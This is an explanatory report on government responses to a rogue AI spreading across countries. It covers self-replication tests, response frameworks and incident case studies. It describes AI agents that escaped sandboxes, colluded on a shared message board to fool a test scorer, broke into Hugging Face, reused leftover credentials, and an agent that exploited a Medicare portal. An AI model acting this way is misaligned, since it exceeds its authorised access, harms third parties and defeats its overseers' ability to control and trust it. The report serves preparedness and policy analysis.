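# Government responses to a rogue AI running in many countries: the options, their costs and the lack of plans

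## What a rogue AI running in many countries would be, and how likely it is

A rogue AI is a general-purpose AI system that keeps running when no person or organisation can direct or stop it. General-purpose AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and code. Companies now use these models as agents that operate a computer by themselves, writing and running commands for hours or days with little supervision. The developer can ordinarily stop a model at any time because it runs in data centres that the developer owns or rents. In the global scenario, the developer can't do this because copies of a misaligned system (one pursuing aims that its makers did not intend) run on rented and hacked computers in many countries, and no single owner or government can reach all of them.

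Nobody has publicly documented such an event, but researchers have begun to rehearse it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first face a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learn that it came from a swarm of uncontrolled AI agents that is spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive.

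Analysts usually call the wider category "loss of control", and their definitions differ enough to change which incidents count. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a strict definition, which Gruetzemacher (2026) quotes and adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*: nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer, and getting it back under control would be impossible or "extremely costly". RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term more broadly, to cases where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

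The Safety Report's definition is based on how hard it is to regain control. It doesn't require harm, but it excludes anything a developer can easily end by stopping its own servers. RAND's definition is based on failed oversight and its possible consequences, so an agent that escaped its restrictions for a single afternoon could qualify if those consequences were bad enough. The Safety Report's narrower definition fits the global scenario better, because the difficulty there is regaining control.

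Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental loss of control, in which, for example, many automated systems interact faster than people can supervise them. A rogue AI belongs to the adversarial kind. The distinction matters because accidental loss of control ends once someone breaks the connection that sustains it, whereas an adversarial AI adapts to attempts to stop it.

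### What a copy needs to keep running

A trained model is a file containing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run it. To work as an agent, the model also needs software that loads the weights and a "harness", the program that passes it instructions and carries out its commands. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only for cases where an agent, unsupervised, puts its weights, its application code and the environment they run in onto other machines.

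A machine running a copy of the AI needs one or more AI chips and electricity. The copy could run without a network connection, but it then couldn't find new machines, coordinate with other copies or affect much else. Somebody also has to pay for the machine, unless the copy gets in with stolen credentials or through a security flaw. So to survive, a copy must either have an income, honest or fraudulent, or keep breaking into machines.

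The developer is missing from this list. When a customer builds an agent on a commercial model, the agent sends each request to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse to answer. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a copy carrying its own weights does not depend on those servers. The weights of the strongest commercial models stay on company servers, so someone, possibly the model itself, would have to steal them before a copy could run elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so no theft is necessary.

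Running a model also takes far less hardware than creating it. In training, a developer feeds trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, through the model and repeatedly adjusts all the weights. That usually occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, against two operations per weight for every token the finished model produces. Take a model with 27 billion weights and suppose that its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

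- Training takes about 6 × 27 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 3.2 × 10²⁴. One Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, would need more than three hundred years for that at its full rated speed.
- Producing one token takes about 54 billion operations, which the same chip gets through in a small fraction of a second.

Memory is the tighter limit when running a model. At two bytes per weight, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes, and the larger version of the A100 chip holds 80. Air and colleagues ran an open-weight model of this size on one such chip, and a model with 122 billion weights on two newer ones. The strongest commercial models are probably a good deal larger (their developers rarely publish the size), so a copy might need a whole server full of chips or several servers. A copy that large could not hide on ordinary laptops, but it might still hide in commercial data centres,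 where such servers are common.

Surviving for a while on a hacked server would be much easier for a rogue AI than lasting indefinitely at global scale. Gruetzemacher lists five things that lasting at that scale would require: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and autonomous robots. Factories and robots are presumably on the list because chips and power stations wear out, and an AI without human cooperation would eventually need some way to replace them.

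### Whether models can copy themselves

In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, named this danger "rogue replication". They treated agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The threat was mostly theoretical at the time because models were not yet capable enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models tested in that period could rent cloud computers, write self-spreading code and extract weights protected by simple security. But they lost track of what they were doing in long tasks and could not reliably set up working copies of themselves.

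AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on the separate skills that replication requires. By the third quarter of 2025, the models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access to them. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being prompted.

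The newest results come from Palisade Research, which in May 2026 tested whether models could carry out the whole sequence of breaking into a machine, copying a model onto it and starting the copy. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of attempts. These commercial models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. The best open-weight model copying itself succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same as GPT-5.4.

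Palisade also tested whether one of the open-weight models could copy itself through a chain of machines in different countries. The model started in Canada and copied itself to the United States. That copy produced another in Finland, which produced one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction. Palisade then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working and able to continue.

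The test has large caveats. The researchers told the model to do all this and arranged for each machine to find the next. Every target had suitable chips, one easy security flaw and no defences, whereas the researchers caution that real networks often have monitoring and tools for blocking attacks (Euronews, 2026). The success rates also exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so safety training still prevents some attempts, though it is less effective for open-weight models, whose users can train the refusals away. On the other hand, the test is already old by the field's standards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was evaluating two months later, is newer than any model tested.

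A model that can replicate may never attempt it, and there is less evidence about whether models would try than about whether they could. Air and colleagues cite a staged 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had control of a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. The events of July 2026 happened outside a staged test, but replication was not the agents' goal.

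### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments that should have kept them away from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck with those began looking for ways to cheat.

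The agents found each other through a software store that all the sandboxes shared, which they turned into a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

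The agents' organisation is more striking than their purpose. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the rest useful information. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in anyway. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a public explainer built on METR's data, quotes three agents that considered warning a human, but there is no evidence that any agent did.

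The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents used previously unknown flaws to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

OpenAI's monitoring played no part in ending the intrusion. A large share of the agents' runs stopped simultaneously around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of separate activity inside its own network, where agents were still expanding their access. On 20 July its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and connected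 the agents to the breach.

OpenAI then stopped the test and cut the research environment's network connections. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away the weights. However, they found one more version of the model running on 29 July.

There had been earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led to an investigation, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. The responders took the store offline and fixed the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the new message board appeared a day later.

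This falls well short of a rogue AI running in many countries. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI, they left only control scripts, stolen credentials and stored files elsewhere, and these were of little use once the agents had stopped. One company could shut the agents down, and its first serious attempt worked. METR's account does not show the agents trying to keep running after the test. OpenAI had to rebuild a good part of its research systems and halt work on a model, which is expensive for a company but hardly "extremely costly" in the Safety Report's sense. Whether the incident meets RAND's definition is debatable.

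The incident is relevant to the harder case in one respect, because stopping the agents responsible did not remove the keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found these and, with no apparent difficulty, used them to regain administrator access.

### How likely the global version is

Somani and colleagues call loss of control "increasingly plausible", citing signs of deception, self-preservation and replication in advanced models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* gives a similar warning, based on AI companies' own reports of models that deceive, manipulate and try to go rogue.

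The most careful assessment is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to rise substantially within months. The companies could withdraw silently or redact what they liked, so the assessment was not a full audit. Still, the July incident four months later looks a lot like the small rogue deployment METR considered plausible.

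METR's conclusion is also much of the reason to think a global rogue AI remains a remote prospect, because it would have to be robust. AISI's results suggest the same, since the improvements it measured came in simplified, controlled environments and persistence was among the weakest skills. Smith and colleagues, who wrote the RAND exercise, stress that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at every intellectual task, was still hypothetical in 2025 and that experts did not agree on what it would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that many in AI policy regard loss of control as close to science fiction. The institute disagrees, but it expects control to slip away gradually as models gain influence over decisions, so a sudden worldwide outbreak would be an unusual case.

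The developers' own rules are harder to interpret. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, and that the 2026 version no longer does so at that level. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that does not delay releases. The companies may consider replication unlikely to cause great harm, or they may only have found it a poor threshold for restrictions.

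One forecast that can already be checked, a "rogue replication" variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that the first self-copying rogue AIs would appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-weight model, and grow to about 100,000 instances by November. No population close to that size has been found. A few well-hidden copies could have gone unnoticed, but the forecast had a fifth of the instances engaged in cyberwarfare, and that many attackers would be hard to miss. The forecast was more accurate about when the first serious misbehaviour would happen than about where.

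Much of the disagreement is about whether a rogue AI's copies would multiply faster than people shut them down. Suppose each copy gets *n* attempts at new machines before it is shut down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The population grows only if *n* × *p* is greater than 1. At the 6% that Palisade measured on the third link of one of its chains, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. At 33% it would need just over three, and at 81% fewer than two. Those rates come from undefended machines, so the real *p* is lower, perhaps much lower, and it varies with the target. But Palisade's results suggest that *p* is rising quickly with each generation of models. *n* depends on how soon the owners of hacked or rented servers notice a problem. OpenAI took from late May until 20 July to understand what its agents were doing, even though it had its own staff, its own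 network and several alerts.

A small rogue deployment that one company can shut down therefore looks like a present risk, and something close to it has happened. No published test has yet shown that an AI could persist well enough for copies around the world to survive a determined effort to find and remove them. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026.

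## Recognising the event and finding out who or what is behind it

Officials would probably first encounter a rogue AI as a cyberattack, or as several that seemed unrelated. Companies would report break-ins, cloud customers would find charges for machines they never rented, and a water or power operator might lose control of some equipment. None of these incidents would point to an AI in particular. Before choosing a response, a government would have to establish that the incidents are connected, that AI agents are carrying them out, and that no person is directing those agents.

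The hardest thing to establish is that no human is directing the AI. Criminals and intelligence services also use AI agents, so an agent found on a hacked server may be under human control. Investigators usually trace an attack through the attackers' habits, such as the code and servers they reuse, the hours they work and the targets that suit their interests. An AI could write new code for every target and work around the clock. It could also use a known group's tools because they work, which would lead investigators to the wrong people. An attack with no recognisable habits would be only weak evidence of a rogue AI, since careful human attackers also try to hide theirs.

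A captured copy of the AI would be much better evidence. The software that runs an agent often records its instructions and actions, so investigators might see what somebody had told the agent to do, or that it had strayed far from its task. They could also compare its weights with those of known models. If they found a match, they would know who trained the model but not who started it, particularly if anyone could have downloaded the weights.

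The possible answers also overlap. A criminal group might launch an agent and then find that it can't stop it. Blaming the group would be correct, but arresting its members would not stop the agent. People trying to contain the agent most need to know whether anyone can still stop it, while diplomats and prosecutors need to know who launched it. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which leaves prosecutors with no clear culprit when an AI acts by itself.

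Private firms hold most of the information that would settle these questions:

- The developer of a commercial model can keep logs of what its agents received as instructions, wrote as reasoning and did.
- Cloud companies know who pays for a machine and how much traffic it exchanges, though normally not what the customer is running on it.
- The owners of hacked systems have the traces of the break-in, if they kept them.

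Intelligence agencies may know what a foreign state was planning, which helps to rule that state in or out. Smith and colleagues expect that the US government could see little of the AI's own behaviour by itself and would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's investigators, not the victim, found out what was responsible. A rogue AI running on stolen or downloaded weights would leave no logs with its developer. A government would then have to piece together evidence from many cloud companies and victims in different countries, each of which would see only a small part of the AI's activity.

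### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which involved a swarm of uncontrolled AI agents, was partly about how officials would act before they understood what was happening. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as cabinet-level members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the group at the start of each of the two turns.

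In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn about the AI agents, which have begun to take over factories and don't communicate with anyone.

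All four groups spent part of the first turn on who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. The response they favoured depended on the answer:

- If China had done it, players regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, and players wanted China in it.
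- If a rogue AI had done it, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading.

Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Beijing would see American forces moving towards Taiwan as preparation for war, and Chinese officials would then be unlikely to open their networks to American investigators. Trying one response and then switching would not be much safer, because a mobilisation is hard to reverse and the agents would keep spreading in the meantime. Cooperating with China would also be dangerous if it were the attacker, because telling its government which American networks were failing would help it aim the next attack.

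The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. A government that doesn't know who attacked it probably doesn't know what the attacker will do next either, so it would be under the most pressure to act forcefully when it was most likely to hit the wrong target.

Most of the other issues RAND's analysts drew from the discussions were practical gaps. Players didn't know which machines the government could shut down selectively, or whether it could coordinate a shutdown at all. They had no list of the infrastructure that most needed unplugging, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They couldn't estimate the economic and social damage from their own emergency measures. Two groups discussed the public's reaction and split over whether to encourage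 people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players saw this as a form of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the response needed. In the second turn, players wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology, partly to work out how to communicate with it.

The capabilities they asked for follow from these gaps. The most relevant one here is a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its origin or owner, and judge whether somebody had released it deliberately or by accident. Players weren't sure whether such a team should sit inside government or take the form of a standing arrangement with AI companies, where most of the experts work. They also wanted:

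- a way to shut down selected vehicles, robots and other machines, arranged in advance with the companies that make and run them;
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis;
- means of counterattacking the AI, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons;
- communications that would still be trustworthy if the AI had compromised the telephone and internet networks;
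- backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis.

### Steps that suit every culprit

Because so much depended on attribution, the players also looked for measures a government could take without it. They called these "no-regret" options:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems;
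- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

The label is a little generous. Isolating a data centre cuts off every customer that relies on it, and somebody has to know which data centres to suspect. Defences that owners have neglected for years won't improve much in a week, so that step belongs mostly to preparation. The three steps still compare fairly well with the alternatives. A government can take them without accusing anyone or getting another country's consent, and it can reverse the isolation of a data centre within hours if the suspicion proves wrong. Isolation also helps with attribution, because a machine that is disconnected but still switched on keeps evidence in its memory that a hasty shutdown would erase.

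The exercise has several limits as evidence. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Only 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and one was an official. RAND chose participants largely for their knowledge of AI policy or interest in it, so they may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI more readily than an ordinary cabinet would. All four groups played the same scenario, with small changes between runs, and RAND's own analysts picked out the key issues from notes.

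This is good enough for its purpose, which was to find questions that officials haven't thought about, but it is weak evidence of what a real government would do. The scenario also skips the hardest step, because the players learn in the second turn that AI agents are responsible. Working that out within a week would be quick. OpenAI needed about nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect its own agents with it, even though it had the logs. An attack that killed 26 people would get far more investigators. Smith and colleagues have suggested that future runs might give players a tool for rapid attribution, which would at least test how much difference such a tool makes.

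### The Medicare breach

A much smaller event in Australia gives a better idea of how long real discovery and notification can take. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without its full safeguards. According to a company statement quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way to make the portal's server run its commands. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

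Emails and text messages released in parliament make it possible to follow the delay almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, which divide into three periods:

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded it but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
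| Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office doesn't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first period ended only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted OpenAI to search billions of earlier training and test runs. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, so it might never have been discovered without that search.

During the second period OpenAI was trying to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI then apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

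The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox that members of the public use to report security flaws, and staff checked it once a day. They opened the email on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived. They began to validate the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, when they also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The email had offered a briefing, but Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*'s reporting. Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard nothing for nine days.

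The email's subject was a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one, checking the flaw and starting to fix it. The unusual part was that an AI had found and used the flaw without anyone asking it to, and no procedure told staff to pass that on. Although national auditors had rated the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective" two years earlier, as Australian Computer Society's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) records, the lack of such a procedure probably mattered more than carelessness. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reached much the same view afterwards. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed its processes well for malicious attacks but not for recognising a new kind of event. Uncertainty about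 whether the incident was new at all kept its wider implications from getting early attention across government.

OpenAI's account also changed after the first notice. Its email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that let a user into a system). Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In a larger emergency, such a correction would matter a good deal because stolen credentials can let agents back in, as leftover keys did at OpenAI in July.

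Some experts doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent might therefore have gone where the site sent it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event counted as a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs at that point. OpenAI said the model ran commands, read program files and wrote a test file to the server, which makes it harder to argue that the agent only went where the site sent it. Outsiders were still arguing about what had happened three months after the event, even though it involved one known model and one known server, and the developer was willing to explain.

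A rogue AI that killed people would attract attention much sooner than this agent did. The Medicare case is a better guide to the period before any deaths, when copies would be spreading unnoticed to poorly secured servers. If the number of copies doubled every week, it would grow about 200-fold in 54 days, and about 9,000-fold in the full 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it.

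### Reporting deadlines

Lawmakers have mostly tried to shorten the middle period, in which a developer knows about an incident and the authorities don't. Fischer and Presta compare the main rules, all of which apply to the developers of the most powerful models:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
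| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

No US federal law clearly requires a report. Counting from 12 August, California's ordinary 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. The actual email came on 10 September. If the number of copies doubled every week, as supposed above, the prime minister's office would have found out when there were a quarter as many copies under the 15-day deadline, or about a thirteenth as many under the 72-hour one. This holds only if the report reaches the government that needs it, and a report to officials in California or Brussels would not by itself have informed anyone in Canberra.

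These reporting deadlines also apply only to incidents that meet a legal definition. California requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The Medicare breach might therefore not have triggered any of the deadlines, despite the anger it caused.

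The European definition is disputed. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report this one.

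Where no rule clearly applies, companies decide for themselves whether and when to disclose an incident. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

On 10 November the Australian government said it would make the reporting of AI breaches compulsory and create a regulator (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), with legislation due in 2027. PM&C had recommended that the government consider fixed deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Misaligned behaviour would be a more useful reporting trigger for a rogue AI than the American one, because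 a developer would have to report an agent that evaded its restrictions even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. A rogue AI running on hacked or rented machines might have no developer watching it. A cloud company with an odd customer or a business with an unexplained intrusion would more likely be the first to notice, but the AI laws in force in California and the EU put reporting duties on developers.

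## Deciding how drastic the response should be

Once officials suspect a rogue AI, they have to decide how much damage they are willing to do to stop it. Disconnecting one data centre mostly inconveniences its customers. Cutting off a country's electricity would stop many more copies of the AI, but it would also kill people, because hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries need power. The choice depends on how dangerous the AI is, how widely it has spread and how confident officials are about both.

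### Matching the measure to the incident

Gruetzemacher proposed a scheme in May 2026 for deciding how drastic a response should be. It first separates incidents in which regaining control would require extreme sacrifices from those in which it would be impossible. No response plan would help with the second kind, so the useful work is to protect the systems an AI would need to seize before an incident begins. Permanently losing control wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, since people might survive without any say over their future. During an emergency, officials probably couldn't tell which kind of incident they faced, so they would have to act as though recovery were possible.

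Recoverable incidents then fall into three classes, according to how much disruption they justify:

| Class | Disruption that the incident justifies | Measures against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to the closure of one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down cloud regions, dividing or cutting networks, disabling robots |
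| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure over wide areas | Cutting off power, halting factories |

Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has got out of one data centre has probably reached many, so an incident that requires closing only two or three is unlikely. Class 1 measures would work only if the AI depended on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which would not be the case if it had spread to people's home computers. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its future.

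For an AI that works against human control, the right class depends on its strategic capability and its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure. These combine into four cases:

| | Little entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | *Nuisance rogue*: resists shutdown and could do harm, but is not hard to contain | *Swarm*: many self-copying agents, unsophisticated individually but hard to eradicate |
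| **Highly capable** | *Self-exfiltration window*: has just escaped and still depends on machines that investigators can identify | *Entrenched power-seeker*: has prepared for attempts to stop it and may control money or physical assets |

(Gruetzemacher calls the last case simply "rogue AI", which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

OpenAI's agents in July 2026 come closest to the nuisance case. The swarm is probably the most relevant case for the next few years, because no single agent has to be brilliant and models can already copy themselves between undefended machines. It fits the three classes badly, because each copy may do too little harm to justify shutting down a cloud region, and copies on home computers would survive the shutdown.

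### Circuit breakers and escalation

The scheme treats accidents differently. Breaking a connection is enough to end them, so they suit a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that is set up in advance and can be reset quickly. The main US stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a safety reading goes out of range, and parts of an electricity grid disconnect when its frequency becomes abnormal. All of these systems work before anyone has found out why the trouble started. The interruption gives people time to find the cause, and a false alarm does relatively little harm.

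A hostile AI could exploit such a system by learning what triggers the cut-off and staying just below that level, or by staying inactive until the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends an escalation ladder, in which people decide on each step and keep it in force until they have verified that it worked. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategists, who wanted each step to signal resolve while leaving the other side a chance to back down. Here the ladder mainly keeps the response proportionate and requires higher authority for harsher measures.

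However, officials shouldn't have to start at the bottom of the ladder. An AI is most vulnerable during the self-exfiltration window, and escalating slowly would give it time to spread. Starting with a Class 1 measure could then do less damage overall than trying three mild measures first and needing Class 2 later.

Responders also have a strong reason to use circuit breakers in the first minutes of any incident, before anyone knows whether it is an accident. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two approaches overlap, but doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an attack. Breakers are easier to prepare because developers and regulators could install them now with little political difficulty, whereas preparing to shut down national infrastructure on purpose would require national security decisions. The breakers could be designed to disconnect the system if they fail.

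### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

Another approach is to sort incidents by the harm they do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, use two measures: severity, or how many people an incident affects and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to stop the harm. The authors, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees:

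- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to stop. One of their examples is an AI agent that deleted a company's database against instructions.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great harm and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* causes permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction.

The boundary between the first two is a loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues reached this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. In that assessment, the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, so a rogue AI that damaged water or power systems would count as a national event at about a tenth of the loss.

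The researchers reviewed 130 works to see where published scenarios fall. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Of those 12, eight were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The researchers conclude that officials shouldn't use the term "loss of control" for small malfunctions, partly because false alarms would make people sceptical of the larger danger. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings.

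The main weakness is that the researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because few of the scenarios described persistence in any detail. Their graph therefore can't show a devastating event that is easy to stop, or a mild one that is almost impossible to stop, such as a quiet swarm. The degrees also describe how an incident turns out, which officials would learn too late. "Bounded" covers everything from a cost of a couple of billion dollars to a global catastrophe, so it could justify anything from replacing some servers to a national blackout. Gruetzemacher's classes are more useful for choosing a measure.

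### Vermeer's three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) is the most detailed study of extreme measures. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that officials have already concluded that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three responses: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the ground, shutting down the global internet, and releasing narrow "tool AI" programs to compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down.

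Vermeer picked these because they could conceivably work worldwide and because the United States might be able to carry them out quickly by itself. Vermeer's reasoning is that a fast-moving crisis would leave no time to start long negotiations with other countries.

Under these criteria, Vermeer doesn't assess cutting power to particular data centres or dividing networks into sections, because both are local measures. Vermeer also leaves out strikes on power stations and computing facilities, and high-powered microwave weapons, because a first look suggested that neither would be easy to use on a global scale. The study is technical, so it doesn't cover attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. Vermeer expects that the excluded options would probably be critical parts of any real strategy.

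The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, but this applies only to sudden worldwide action by one country. Vermeer notes that governments that had planned together could instead take rapid local and national measures, probably with less collateral damage. The conclusion also fits the United States better than most other countries, few of which could attempt the nuclear or internet options alone. Gruetzemacher, who relies on this paper, was one of its two peer reviewers, so the two works are not fully independent.

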